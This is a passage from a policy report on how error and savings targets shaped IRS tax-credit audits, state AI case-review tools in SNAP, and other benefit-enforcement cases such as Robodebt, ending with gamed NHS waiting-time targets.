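| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $2.3bn | $13m |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $4.1bn | $134m |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $4.0bn | $23m |
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $8.9bn | $99m |

The IRS's actual audit rates were 3.00% for Black claimants and 1.04% for others. The model that predicted credit overclaims produced very similar rates. This similarity is good evidence that the IRS was pursuing a similar objective, especially as public documents describe the Dependent Database's purpose as finding people who don't qualify for the credits.

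Predicting total underreporting instead would have found 79% more unpaid tax from the same number of audits. It would also have reversed the racial gap, with non-Black claimants audited at 3.8 times the rate of Black claimants.

The two objectives prioritize different mistakes. Suppose one claimant wrongly claims a nephew who lived with her for only five months, and receives $3,000 too much in credits. Another hides most of the income from his building business, which gets him an extra $1,000 in credits and saves him $12,000 in income tax. A model that counts only credits ranks the aunt first, by $3,000 to $1,000, while one that counts all underreported tax ranks the builder first, by $13,000 to $3,000.

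In the simulations based on true amounts, 80% of the returns with the largest credit overclaims included an ineligible dependent, and 27% underreported business income. Among the returns with the most underreporting overall, 27% included an ineligible dependent and 86% underreported business income. The maximum credit limits how much a family can overclaim, but not how much income it can hide.

Errors about dependents were more common among Black claimants (27%) than among others (16%). The researchers suggest that lower marriage rates contribute, because the rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help support the child. Claimants who hid the most business income were disproportionately non-Black.

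The objective explains only part of the gap. If the IRS had known exactly who overclaimed the most credits, it would have audited Black claimants at a rate 1.08 percentage points higher than others, compared with the actual difference of 1.96 points. Prediction errors may account for some of the rest. The IRS uses birth certificates to check family relationships, for example, but the father's details were missing for 54% of Black claimants' returns with children and 37% of others'. The researchers' own model performed about as well, with a much smaller gap, after they removed six features whose distributions differed by race.

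### Any error or the most dollars

An agency must also decide whether to predict the chance of an error (classification) or its size (regression). Suppose one return has a 90% chance of a $500 error and another has a 40% chance of a $20,000 error. Classification ranks the first return higher because an error is more likely, but regression ranks the second higher because its expected error is $8,000, compared with $450 for the first.

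Emily Black, Hadi Elzayn and colleagues (2022) write in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* that the IRS's general audit model has historically been a classifier. They found that more flexible classifiers shifted audits from high-income to middle-income taxpayers, and that the choice between classification and regression was "highly consequential".

The effect on race is less clear. In January 2023, Stanford HAI reported that predicting whether a return was wrong by at least $100 would lead to more audits of Black taxpayers, while predicting the amount would lead to more audits of others. The later version of the research found that this depended on what the model counted. Predicting any error was worse for Black claimants than predicting the amount when the model counted all underreported tax, but it produced a smaller racial gap when the model counted only credits. Since the IRS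 concentrated on credits, the researchers concluded that a preference for likely errors over large ones did not explain the gap they had found.

A low share of audits that end without changes is not a strong reason to look only for overclaimed credits either. In the simulations, 89% of the returns selected for predicted credit overclaims had underreported tax, compared with 90% of those selected for predicted total underreporting. The average amount underreported was $5,952 when returns were selected for credit overclaims and $10,164 when they were selected for total underreporting. An agency that measured only how often it found an error would see almost no difference between the two methods. In practice, though, a narrow postal audit might not uncover hidden business income.

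### Targets, costs and staffing

The IRS's focus on credits is consistent with the improper-payment target. An overclaimed credit raises the official error rate. The White House budget office had designated all three credits in the simulations as high-priority programmes. Finding hidden income improves that error rate only if the person also received too much credit.

But heavy auditing of EITC claimants dates from a 1997 deal, five years before the first improper-payment law. In that deal, House Republicans and the Clinton administration preserved the credit's funding in return for stricter enforcement. Elzayn and colleagues add that improper-payment law effectively requires a minimum number of random EITC audits to measure errors, but does not directly restrict how many ordinary audits the IRS conducts. Congress does not require the agency to prioritize overclaimed credits over other unpaid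 tax.

The audits also could not have brought the EITC error rate close to the 10% ceiling. The simulated credit model selected roughly 410,000 returns a year, which overclaimed an average of $5,144 in credits, or $2.1 billion in all. The EITC paid out about $60 billion in 2014. Even if all the overclaims had been in the EITC and the IRS had stopped every one before payment, the error rate would have fallen by only about 3.5 percentage points.

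Cost is a better explanation for the choice of audits, which makes sense for a manager with a fixed staff. At the simulated costs, the $13 million that pays for the credit audits would pay for only about a tenth as many audits aimed at total underreporting. At their average yield, these would find around $400 million, compared with $2.3 billion from the credit audits. The IRS could start with the most promising returns, but they would have to yield almost six times the average to make up the difference.

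For the government as a whole, they look much worse. Spending another $121 million on examiners' time would find $1.8 billion more, or about $15 for every extra dollar. The return is still about $6 under the researchers' higher cost estimates, which come from the intensive random audits. These figures omit the costs of appeals, court cases and overheads, and the IRS does not collect everything it finds. But the costs would have to be many times higher to cancel out the gain.

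Congress sets the IRS's budget, and cuts had pushed the agency towards auditing by mail. According to Emily Black and colleagues, the number of examiners who conduct mail audits fell by 15% between 2010 and 2019, while the number who conduct in-person audits, which the IRS uses more for wealthier taxpayers, fell by 25% to 40%.

Staffing does not fully explain the selection. The researchers also simulated keeping the number of business audits at its existing level. Under this constraint, selecting returns by total underreported tax led to more audits of Black claimants than without the constraint, but fewer than under the IRS's actual system. The IRS could therefore have reduced the gap without moving more staff to business audits. The improper-payment target probably reinforced the focus on credits, but there is more direct evidence for the influence of the 1997 deal and the low cost of postal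 audits. The IRS keeps its selection methods confidential, which makes it hard to separate these influences further.

### The IRS's admission and the position in 2026

In May 2023, IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel wrote to Senator Ron Wyden that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that it might be auditing Black taxpayers disproportionately. Werfel said the IRS was considering "optimizing on broader tax issues rather than focusing on EITC overclaims", which is close to the change the researchers had simulated.

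In a second letter that September, the IRS said its internal work had validated the general findings (IRS, 2023). It promised to substantially reduce audits by mail of the EITC and several other credits in fiscal 2024 and to move staff to other priorities. It had already changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and said tests suggested that this would reduce the disparity and increase the return on each audit. It was also piloting two other ways of selecting EITC returns and promised to publish the results.

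If the IRS halved its EITC audits but kept the 2014 selection rule, it would audit about 1.50% of Black claimants and 0.52% of others. The gap between the two rates would fall from 1.96 to 0.98 percentage points, but Black claimants would still be 2.9 times as likely to be audited. To change that ratio, the IRS would have to change its predictions or what it tries to predict.

Pressure over the error rate has since increased. Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* that the improper payment rate for refundable tax credits as a whole rose from 21.9% in fiscal 2024 to 26.5%, or about $28.1 billion, in fiscal 2025. Fewer audits may have contributed by weakening deterrence, but the rate rose by more than the 2014 audits could have directly reduced it.

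The IRS also has fewer people to carry out audits. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025, as the agency lost thousands of auditors and other employees. The staff losses make it harder for the IRS to switch to targeting total underreporting, because those audits need experienced examiners who can check a business's accounts.

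In 2023 the IRS was already using AI to help identify large partnerships, a form of business often owned by wealthy investors, that might be underpaying tax. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the agency had hundreds of uses for AI and had not assessed the risks of some of them. More capable software could make complex audits cheaper by reading business records, or let the IRS send many more letters about tax credits at almost no cost.

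## AI case review in US food assistance since 2025

Several US states now use AI to look for mistakes in SNAP cases, and others are buying similar tools. From October 2027, states with high error rates will have to pay part of their residents' food benefits, whereas the IRS has never been fined for a high error rate. The tools are too new for anyone outside the agencies to know how well they work. SNAP caseloads fell by about 10% in the ten months after Congress passed this requirement, and by half in Arizona, but no evidence so far connects the AI tools with that decline.

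### The cost share

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed on 4 July 2025, ties each state's share of SNAP benefit costs to its payment error rate. The national rate was 10.62% in fiscal 2025. *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* (Bergh and Rosenbaum, 2026) breaks this down into overpayments of 9.28% and underpayments of 1.33%. Bergh and Rosenbaum work at the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington research organisation that wants Congress to repeal the cost share. The table gives the error-rate bands and the number of states in each in fiscal 2025.

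| Payment error rate | Share of benefits the state pays | States in fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | 9 |
| 6% to 7.99% | 5% | 6 |
| 8% to 9.99% | 10% | 16 |
| 10% to 13.32% | 15% | 13 |
| 13.33% or more | 15%, after a temporary exemption | 6, plus Washington, D.C. |

For fiscal 2028, the first year, a state can choose whether its fiscal 2025 or 2026 error rate sets its share. The fiscal 2026 rate alone sets the share for fiscal 2029, and from fiscal 2030 the share depends on the rate three years earlier. States with error rates of 13.33% or more in fiscal 2025 pay nothing until fiscal 2029, and those at that level in fiscal 2026 pay nothing until fiscal 2030. According to Corinth, Alaska's senators reportedly gave their support in exchange for this exemption. Alaska has the highest error rate in the country (23.15%).

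Bergh and Rosenbaum estimate that states will owe about $9 billion in the first year. A small difference in a state's error rate can greatly increase what it owes. Michigan's rate of 9.89% would cost it 10% of benefits, or about $300 million, and a rate 0.11 percentage points higher would have raised that amount by half.

The exemption also rewards some states for having high error rates. New Jersey cut its error rate from 14.33% to 6.86% in a single year, the largest improvement of any state, and could owe about $100 million as a result. At its old rate it would have owed nothing in the first year. In June 2026 the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, accused officials in New Mexico and Maryland of trying to keep their rates high enough for the exemption. USDA published the fiscal 2025 rates three weeks later. New Mexico's had risen from 14.61% to 16.81%, which is consistent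 with the accusation but doesn't prove it. Maryland's had fallen from 13.64% to 13.08%, just low enough to lose the exemption.

The same act made errors more likely. It immediately changed the rules on work, immigration status and utility costs, and from October 2026 it cuts the federal share of states' administrative costs from 50% to 25%. For 120 days after a rule change, the resulting mistakes normally don't count toward a state's error rate. USDA started that period on the day the act became law, and Bergh and Rosenbaum report that states received the last of the preliminary guidance one day before the period ended.

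### How much of the rate is chance

*The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance* (Bauer and Schanzenbach, 2026) examines how precisely the quality control sample measures a state's error rate. In fiscal 2023, reviewers checked 45,467 cases out of 22.2 million households. Federal staff re-reviewed only 155 cases in Delaware and 428 in Wisconsin, the fewest and the most of any state. The average standard error was about 1.1 percentage points, so a typical 95% confidence interval was 4.4 points wide, more than twice the two-point width of the middle bands of the cost share.

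Suppose that a state's true error rate is 7%, in the middle of the 5% band, and that the standard error is 1.1 points. If sampling errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of a measured rate below 6% is

Φ((6 − 7)/1.1) = Φ(−0.91) ≈ 18%,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance of a measured rate of 8% or more is also 18%. The state would therefore land in the wrong band about 36% of the time, even if the accuracy of its payments never changed. In the first year, the choice between two rates works in its favour, because the chance that at least one of them is below 6% is 1 − 0.82², or about 33%.

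The older SNAP penalties allow for sampling uncertainty in a state's error rate, but the cost share is based on the measured rate alone. Bauer and Schanzenbach calculate from fiscal 2023 figures that if Montana's cases had been sampled again, the state would have had a 52% chance of owing 5% of benefits and a 48% chance of owing nothing.

They conclude that a state's share is "largely random with regard to the cost-shift bins", which weakens the incentive to improve. Despite this randomness, better accuracy still saves a state money on average. In the example above, the state's share averages 5.0% of benefits if its true error rate is 7%, and 2.7% if it is 6%. If the state paid out $2 billion a year in benefits, lowering its true error rate from 7% to 6% would save it an average of about $47 million.

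Error rates are also fairly stable from year to year. Corinth finds that the fiscal 2024 rates account for 76% of the variation between states in fiscal 2025. The sample is large enough to easily distinguish South Dakota (2.5%) from Alaska (23.2%), but too small to reliably distinguish Michigan (9.9%) from Arizona (10.8%), even though Arizona's share of benefit costs would be 50% larger.

Sampling noise also makes it hard to tell from the official error rate whether an AI tool works. The difference between two years' rates has a standard error of about 1.1 × √2, or 1.6 percentage points. If a tool lowered the true rate by one point, the measured rate would still rise about a quarter of the time.

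### Michigan's case reader

Michigan's tool, the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA), combines AI with fixed rules to look for errors and inconsistencies before staff approve a case, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, which draws on Rebecca Plevin's reporting for the news site Proof News. States Newsroom reports in *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) that the tool runs on Vertex AI, a Google platform for generative and conventional machine-learning models.

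David Knezek, the chief operating officer of Michigan's health and human services department, told state senators in March 2026 that the department had carried out 17,500 of these reviews in three months. Blake links the reviews to $150,000 in potential payment errors, but Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports that Knezek attributed that sum to about 1,500 case reads.

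Knezek's quoted remarks don't make clear whether the 1,500 cases were an ordinary batch or the only ones among the 17,500 in which the tool found errors. SNAP households receive about $360 a month on average, so at Michigan's error rate a randomly chosen case would contain about $36 of error. If the 1,500 cases were an ordinary batch, the tool found about $100 per case, almost three times as much as random checks would find. If they were the only cases in which it found errors, it found less than $9 per review, about a quarter of the expected error.

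These were also only potential errors. Blake reports that state officials have not disclosed how often MiCARA wrongly flags a case. Without that rate, nobody outside the department can work out how much of the $150,000 involved actual errors.

Knezek was inconsistent about which cases the tool would target. He told the senators that it would target those most likely to lead to a payment error, then that it could target "the ones that are most likely for fraud". A model trained to find ordinary mistakes would flag many honest people.

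He also said that households of one or two people have the most errors, while larger households have the largest errors in dollars. Like the IRS, Michigan must therefore choose between finding the most errors and finding the most money. The payment error rate is measured in dollars, which favours checking larger households.

Michigan is spending a total of $37.5 million to lower its error rate, according to *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate* (McClallen, 2026). The rate rose from 9.53% to 9.89% in fiscal 2025. That year ended in September 2025, before the three months of reviews that Knezek described, so the increase is not evidence that MiCARA failed.

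### Risk scores in Nevada and beyond

Nevada has spent about $1 million on a system from the software company SAS. The system gives SNAP cases a risk score each month so that staff can start with the cases where an error is most likely and would involve the most money. SAS reports that caseworkers found $130,000 in monthly overpayments during the first two months.

Nevada's error rate was 6.22% in fiscal 2025. Bergh and Rosenbaum estimate its potential cost share at about $50 million a year, which implies benefits of roughly $83 million a month. If staff corrected $130,000 of counted overpayments every month, the error rate would fall to about 6.07%. Correcting that amount would remove only a fortieth of the state's errors, but it would achieve about two-thirds of the reduction the state needs to avoid the cost share. SAS argues that the system will also help families get the full amount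 they qualify for, but it reports no underpayments found.

West Virginia has spent almost $900,000 on the same product and expects it to be fully operational by early 2027. Florida's legislature approved $4 million for machine learning to reduce SNAP errors. Garcia's *Florida may hire an AI vendor* reports that Republican leaders added the money just before finalising the state budget. In August 2026 seven Democratic members of Congress from Florida objected to spending it on "relatively unproven" technology. New York City uses AI to find mismatched calculations before staff process a case, a city official told ArcaMax.

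The prices are low compared with what a state could save by moving down one band. The table compares each state's spending with Bergh and Rosenbaum's estimates for one year's cost share. The last column shows the chance of success at which the purchase would break even, calculated as the price divided by the saving.

| State | Spending on the tool | Saving from moving down one band | Break-even chance |
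|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | $4 million | $300 million | 1.3% |
| Nevada | $1 million | $50 million | 2% |
| West Virginia | $0.9 million | $30 million | 3% |

The calculation leaves out the time staff spend on flagged cases and any harm to claimants. Even so, a state could reasonably buy a tool it expected to fail, so the number of states buying these tools is poor evidence that they work.

States can also adapt their checks to the way USDA counts errors. In *Is This Working?*, US Digital Response, which gave free technical help to Arizona, Maryland and North Carolina, advises states to focus on errors above the $58 tolerance. A tool that followed this advice would miss a family that the state underpaid by $50 every month, or $600 a year.

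### What happens to a flagged household

Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say the software helps caseworkers and does not replace their decisions. This is an important difference from MiDAS, Michigan's unemployment system. But Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, told States Newsroom that reviewers need to understand the limits of AI systems to avoid deferring to them too much.

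An eligible household can lose its benefits because of a wrong flag, even if the caseworker is careful and follows procedure. Suppose the software misreads a payslip and the caseworker asks for another copy. The letter goes to an old address, the household doesn't reply, and the caseworker closes the case for lack of documents. If the software flags 1,000 correct cases and 5% of those households don't respond in time, 50 eligible households lose their food assistance.

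Removing households that the state had been paying correctly would slightly raise its error rate, but the effect would be far too small to notice. Managers therefore get almost no warning from the payment error rate that a tool is causing wrongful denials. USDA's case and procedural error rate might include some of these denials, but it does not separate cases that software had flagged from other cases.

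According to Blake, Nevada says its system has not led to any wrongful denials or delays. The best check would be for independent reviewers to re-examine a random sample of flagged cases in which staff later refused or reduced benefits, and a similar sample of unflagged cases. Neither Nevada's statement nor the Michigan testimony mentions such a test. As described, SAS analyses active cases and MiCARA reviews cases before approval, so neither tool looks for people the state has already wrongly turned away.

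The American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan asked the state for records about MiCARA in July 2026. One of its lawyers, Phil Mayer, wanted evidence that the tool works, including on complicated applications and those from people whose first language is not English. The group also asked whether the state had obtained the necessary federal approval. In its request, *AI SNAP Benefits FOIA* (2026), it complained that there had been little public discussion of the decision to use AI. Advocates elsewhere told Axios in June that there was little evidence of safeguards.

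### Arizona

Arizona's SNAP caseload fell by 50% between June 2025 and April 2026. The state had aimed to lower its error rate from 10.8% in fiscal 2025 to below 6% in fiscal 2026. Corinth calculates that reaching this goal could save Arizona about $0.6 billion over two years. Among other measures, officials required more documents from applicants and monitored recipients' incomes more regularly.

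Arizona apparently refused applicants who could not prove who lived in their household, even when it had no reason to doubt them. Some reported being told to get a signed statement from someone who could confirm that nobody else lived there. Federal rules require such proof only when the information is questionable, and Arizona has since changed its policy to match, according to Bergh and Rosenbaum.

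The state had also laid off hundreds of eligibility workers shortly before it increased the paperwork. People who could produce the documents still went without benefits because they could not get through by phone for the required interview. Others waited months for a decision.

Blame is hard to divide between paperwork and staff cuts because together they can cause a backlog that neither would cause alone. For example, a hypothetical office that receives 1,000 applications a day and can process 1,200 could still process 1,080 after losing 10% of its staff. If it kept its staff but new documents made each application take 20% longer, it could process exactly 1,000. With both changes, it could process only 900, and the backlog would grow by 100 applications a day.

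New work requirements probably explain some of the decline. The act raised their upper age limit from 54 to 64, extended them to parents of older children and made it harder to exempt areas with few jobs. But these rules apply throughout the country, and the national caseload fell by only a fifth as much as Arizona's. Work requirements could account for more of the difference if Arizona had relied heavily on local exemptions.

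Arizona's error rate suggests that the state removed more than just the people who should never have received benefits. In fiscal 2025 all its counted errors, including underpayments, came to 10.8% of benefits. Even if every one of those dollars had gone to an ineligible household, removing those households would have reduced spending by about 11%. Ineligible households could make up a larger share of the caseload than of the spending, but only if their benefits were unusually small. The new rules made some other people ineligible, and some households would have left anyway, but many of those who lost benefits were probably eligible.

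Arizona's potential bill falls with its caseload, even if its payments become no more accurate. A 15% share of benefits would be $293 million based on fiscal 2025 spending, but Bergh and Rosenbaum estimate $200 million based on spending in the first half of fiscal 2026. The state would save $93 million, while its residents receive over $600 million less in food assistance.

Bergh and Rosenbaum suspect that Arizona used paperwork to shrink the programme before the cost share began. The state said it wanted to lower its error rate, and the policy documents they cite show stricter checks but no plan to cut the caseload. Arizona later decided to relax the household rule. If participation then recovers while staffing and work requirements stay the same, paperwork was probably a major cause of the decline.

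### Comparing the states

After Arizona's experience, many commentators suspected that the cost share was driving people off SNAP nationally. Corinth tests this by comparing states with stronger and weaker reasons to lower their fiscal 2026 error rate. States with error rates between 6% and 13.33% had the strongest reason, because a lower rate could reduce their cost share in both of the first two years. States below 6% expected to owe nothing in the first year, and states above 13.33% could delay payment by keeping their rates high.

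| Error rate in fiscal 2024 | States, including D.C. | Incentive to lower the rate | Average change in caseload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 8 | Weak | −7.0% |
| 6% to 13.33% | 33 | Strong | −10.3% |
| Above 13.33% | 10 | Weakest | −7.2% |

Without Arizona, the average for the middle group is −9.0%. Corinth then uses a regression to follow the three groups month by month. In simplified form it is

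ln(Cₛₜ) = αₛ + λₜ + β₉ₜ,

where Cₛₜ is the caseload of state s in month t, αₛ allows for lasting differences between states, and λₜ allows for anything that affects all states equally in a given month. The last term, for a group of states in a given month, measures how far that group has departed from the low-error group since June 2025. None of the differences is statistically significant. When Corinth gives larger states more weight, the states with the weakest incentive have, if anything, the largest decline.

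This is good evidence against the simple theory that states cut their caseloads in proportion to how much a lower error rate would save them. The cost share could still have had an effect. If every state tightened its checks because of the new law, λₜ would absorb the whole effect and the three groups would look alike. Corinth acknowledges this limit.

States appear to have responded in similar ways. In a survey by the American Public Human Services Association, 74% of the 39 states that replied had revised their interviews and added more probing questions. Georgia's error rate was above 13.33% in both fiscal 2024 and 2025, so the state had little immediate reason to lower it, but it now makes most households renew their benefits twice as often. Every state will be subject to the cost share from fiscal 2030, and cautious officials might act before then.

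Bergh and Rosenbaum attribute much of the national decline in SNAP participation to states' efforts to limit their costs. They point out that the program has lost more than 4.5 million people, a larger drop than the Congressional Budget Office projected, and that probably more than 1.5 million of them are children, whom the act did not directly target. People subject to the new work rules are therefore unlikely to account for the whole decline. But these figures do not separate the effect of those efforts from the effects of staff shortages, confusion over the new rules or the 43-day government shutdown in autumn 2025. Caseloads were also falling modestly before the act.

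AI probably did not cause most of the decline in SNAP caseloads. Florida's caseload had fallen by 21% by April 2026, before its legislature approved funding for an AI tool. West Virginia's system was not yet fully operational. Michigan was already using MiCARA, but its caseload fell by 7%, less than the national average. Rahman (2026), in *167K Michiganders fell off SNAP since last summer*, attributes the state's decline to work requirements and paperwork.

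Nevada's caseload fell by almost 19%, or tens of thousands of households. But the $130,000 in monthly overpayments that its caseworkers found equals the full benefits of only about 360 average households. The software could still have caused other households to lose benefits through extra requests for documents, and the overpayment figure would not include those losses.

### The case for the law and the attempts to delay it

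Angela Rachidi, Corinth's colleague at the American Enterprise Institute, defends the cost share in *Why Congress Shouldn’t Change SNAP’s New Payment Error Approach* (2026). She argues that overpayments hurt poor families because states must try to recover the money, often by reducing later benefits. Underpayments cause immediate hardship, so caseworkers already have a reason to avoid them. They have less reason to avoid overpayments, and until now states had little financial reason to press caseworkers to do so.

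The point about repayment is strong. According to Bergh and Rosenbaum, state agencies caused more than half of the money overpaid in fiscal 2023, yet households typically have to repay it even when the agency made the mistake. But Rachidi reports that states eventually recover less than 20% of overpayments, which limits the harm. Rachidi also does not weigh that harm against the harm to eligible people whom states turn away. Congress could make states pay for both overpayments and wrongful denials, which would keep the incentive Rachidi wants without rewarding excessive paperwork.

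In January 2026 the National Governors Association and eight other groups representing state and local governments and their officials asked Congress to delay the cost share until fiscal 2030. According to Debt Dispatch's *Don’t Trade SNAP Accountability for Farm Subsidies*, Senate Democrats made a delay a central demand in negotiations over the farm bill, which authorises SNAP, and some Republicans privately signalled that they might agree. Senator John Boozman, an Arkansas Republican, proposed a one-year delay.

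The House passed a farm bill in April 2026 that kept the cost share unchanged. Senate Republicans accepted a delay to the cost share in their version, but by early September the Senate had failed to pass it. Bauer and Schanzenbach want Congress to repeal the cost share because a delay would leave the sampling problem unsolved. At the end of November, Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) still described states as facing the penalties.

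States must plan for a bill they cannot yet calculate, because USDA may not finalise the fiscal 2026 error rates until 30 June 2027, the day before the budget year begins in most states.

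## What the cases share and where they differ

From October 2027, US states that pay too much of their SNAP money in the wrong amounts will be charged for it. None of the other five cases had quite this kind of target. Dutch and Australian officials worked towards a sum of money, while Cnaf had both error ceilings and a rising fraud target. Nobody has found a specific numerical target behind Michigan's design.

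| Case | Who set the target | Kind of target | What it counted | What it left out | System | Who had to prove what | How long errors lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan unemployment insurance | No specific target known | General federal pressure to cut overpayments | Wrong payments in a sample | False accusations | Fixed rules | Claimants had to answer a questionnaire in 10 or 14 days or be found guilty of fraud | 22 months, plus two years of review |
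| Dutch childcare benefits | Two ministries | Savings | €25m a year in benefits not paid | Wrongful refusals | Risk scores and manual investigations | Parents had to prove entitlement with complete paperwork | About ten years for the all-or-nothing rule |
| Australia's Robodebt | Human Services, then Cabinet | Savings | Money recovered | Debts that did not exist | Fixed rule (income averaging) | Recipients had to disprove a debt up to five years old | More than four years |
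| French family benefits | The state and Cnaf, by contract | Error ceilings and a fraud yield | Uncorrected errors, detected fraud | Needless inspections | Risk scores | An inspector had to find an overpayment | Disputed; scoring began in 2010 |
| US tax-credit audits | Congress | Error ceiling of 10% | Credits paid in the wrong amount | Other unpaid tax, wrongful refusals | Rules and risk scores | Claimants had to prove eligibility by post | Racial gap present by 2010, admitted in 2023 |
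| SNAP | Congress and USDA | Error rate with bonuses and penalties, later a cost share | Over- and underpayments above a tolerance | Wrongful denials | None at first; now rules, risk scores and generative AI | Households had to document their circumstances | About 2008 to 2015 for falsified rates; unknown for AI |

The long delays in the last column all arose because the figures managers watched did not get worse when the agency made a mistake against a claimant, and sometimes improved. A false Robodebt demand looked like a saving until someone cancelled it. Courts, auditors, journalists and academics therefore did most of the correcting. Michigan is a partial exception, because the agency's own staff told its director that the system was finding fraud too often.

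These cases can't show how often targets lead to harm. They are well known because something went wrong or critics took the agency to court. Every US state faced the same federal pressure as Michigan, yet the Michigan agency's director testified that nobody had automated fraud decisions before.

### How strong the evidence is

The link between a target and a system's design is documented if records or admissions show that officials chose the design to meet the target. It is plausible if the design suits the target and officials knew about the target, but no such record or admission has been found. It is weak if something else explains the design at least as well.

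For Robodebt, the link between the savings target and averaging is documented. According to Andrew Whitecross, Mark Withnell refused to drop the doubtful cases because the savings would then be too small, and the later drafts support this. But the influence ran both ways, since officials thought of averaging first and then estimated how much money it would bring in. The target better explains why officials kept averaging despite the legal warnings than where the idea came from.

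The link is also documented for the falsified SNAP reviews, because Virginia and Wisconsin admitted what their reviewers had done. It is only plausible for the newer AI tools. States openly bought them to lower their error rates, but outsiders know too little about how the tools work to say whether the target determined what the tools look for.

The Dutch case is plausible overall. It is well documented that managers moved staff from handling parents' objections to doing extra checks in order to reach the €25 million target. But the benefits office had adopted the all-or-nothing rule years before anyone set that target.

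The link between the targets and the model is plausible in France too, though only just. Cnaf's model is designed to find large overpayments, which suits the agency's fraud and recovery targets. Cnaf chose that focus in 2018, five years before the current contract. But it reconsidered the choice under the contract and kept it, which is the main reason not to call the link weak.

The link to targets is weak for the tax-credit audits. Heavy auditing of low earners began with a political deal in 1997, before the first improper-payment law, and postal audits are cheap. The link is also weak for Michigan, where the state's consultants clearly wanted more findings of fraud, but that is not the same as having a numerical target.

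These grades depend partly on who investigated. Australian investigators could demand emails and question officials, while the IRS keeps its selection methods confidential. Better access might strengthen some of the weaker grades, but not necessarily. The Dutch parliamentary committee questioned ministers under oath and still heard that one of the savings targets had put little pressure on anyone.

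### From a target to a false accusation

All six measures left out at least some of the harm to claimants. In the United States, data on this harm sometimes exist, since unemployment insurance and SNAP have separate measures that cover wrongful denials, but little or no money depends on them. Cnaf's error ceilings come closest to including the harm because they count money that the funds owe to claimants, but they omit the distress caused by an inspection that finds nothing.

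Automation then made each accusation cheap. Robodebt sent about as many letters in a week as the number of files staff had reviewed in a year. Suppose each successful demand brings in $1,000. If each case takes $200 of staff time, the agency needs one success in five to cover its costs, but at $2 per case it needs only one in 500. An agency that counts only its own costs can therefore make money even if almost all its demands are wrong.

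Dutch officials made many decisions by hand, and reached large numbers of parents by treating all of a childminding agency's customers as suspects. The scandal there did not depend on accusations being easy to make. In France, an inspector still has to open each file, which limits how many people a bad score can hurt. The SNAP reviewers who hid errors needed no software and accused nobody.

The agencies in Michigan and Australia also moved the burden of proof to the claimant. Michigan's agency went further by treating a claimant's silence as proof of intent to deceive as well as of an overpayment. Tax-credit claimants and Dutch parents already had to support their claims with documents, so software did not create that burden. Arizona officials increased the documentation burden by changing policy.

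Once the burden has moved, a lack of challenges can be mistaken for accuracy, as Michigan's final review shows. The agency set aside 4,955 cases that had already been through an appeal and re-examined 62,784 other findings, overturning 70% of them. If it counted cases and findings in the same way, only about 7% of the total had been through an appeal.

Officials more often treated the right to appeal as a sufficient safeguard, or treated silence as confirmation, than argued that few appeals meant few mistakes. There is little direct evidence of them making that argument. When a taxpayer doesn't answer an IRS audit letter, for instance, the audit normally looks productive. Australian officials did not change course even when people appealed and won.

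Only Robodebt clearly included the whole sequence, from setting a savings target to discounting appeals. Michigan's case included every step except starting from a known numerical target. The French and SNAP cases involve a target and an algorithm but lack several of the other steps, so it would be a mistake to treat either as another Robodebt.

### Other explanations

Harsh rules, especially the all-or-nothing rule, explain the Dutch scandal better than the savings target does. Michigan's fourfold penalty also made false accusations far more costly for claimants. But Australian law was not harsh in this way, and officials had to depart from it to produce the debts.

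Hostility to claimants is harder to test as an explanation, because a demand to find more fraud may itself express hostility. Ministers in Australia and the Netherlands did use tough language. But Michigan's consultants complained that the agency's staff were too reluctant to call people fraudsters, which suggests that the software replaced a more lenient culture. The preface to the Robodebt Royal Commission's report describes something closer to indifference, remarking on "how little thought was given to how it would affect welfare recipients". Hostility also explains the tax-credit audits poorly, because in simulations, changing what the model predicted was enough to reverse the racial gap.

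A shortage of staff clearly encouraged automation, most of all in Australia, but both Human Services and the Michigan agency could have automated their work without issuing the doubtful debts or fraud findings. The Dutch office had extra staff and used them to pursue the target.

Bad data produced by averaging income is the most direct explanation for many of the false accusations in Michigan and Australia. An article in Austaxpolicy points out that averaging was especially unreliable for students, because Australia's academic and tax years do not coincide. The tax records were adequate for collecting tax, and the mistake was using them to establish fortnightly earnings.

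Competition for bonuses accounts for the falsified SNAP reviews better than these other explanations do. In the other cases, the target is at most one cause among several. Its clearest effect was in the Netherlands and Australia, where it gave officials a reason to keep the programs running.

### Hospital waiting times in England

Targets can also work. In 2000 the English government began pushing hard to shorten waits in the National Health Service (NHS), the tax-funded health system. It aimed to cut the maximum wait for planned hospital treatment in stages, from 18 months to six by the end of 2005. It published star ratings for each hospital, and managers who missed the main targets could lose their jobs.

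*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes this as a system of "targets and terror" and compares it with Soviet production planning. Reported performance improved quickly. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in hospital emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the second quarter of 2004. By March 2003, almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than a year for planned treatment, compared with 10% of those on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had adopted the star ratings.

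Some of the improvement was false. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had altered response times to bring them under an eight-minute target. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff could be sure of seeing them within four hours of entering. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which did not count toward the target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

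In 2004/05, hospitals officially reported that 96% of emergency patients left within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had. Nobody had systematically audited the data, so Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the improvement was real.

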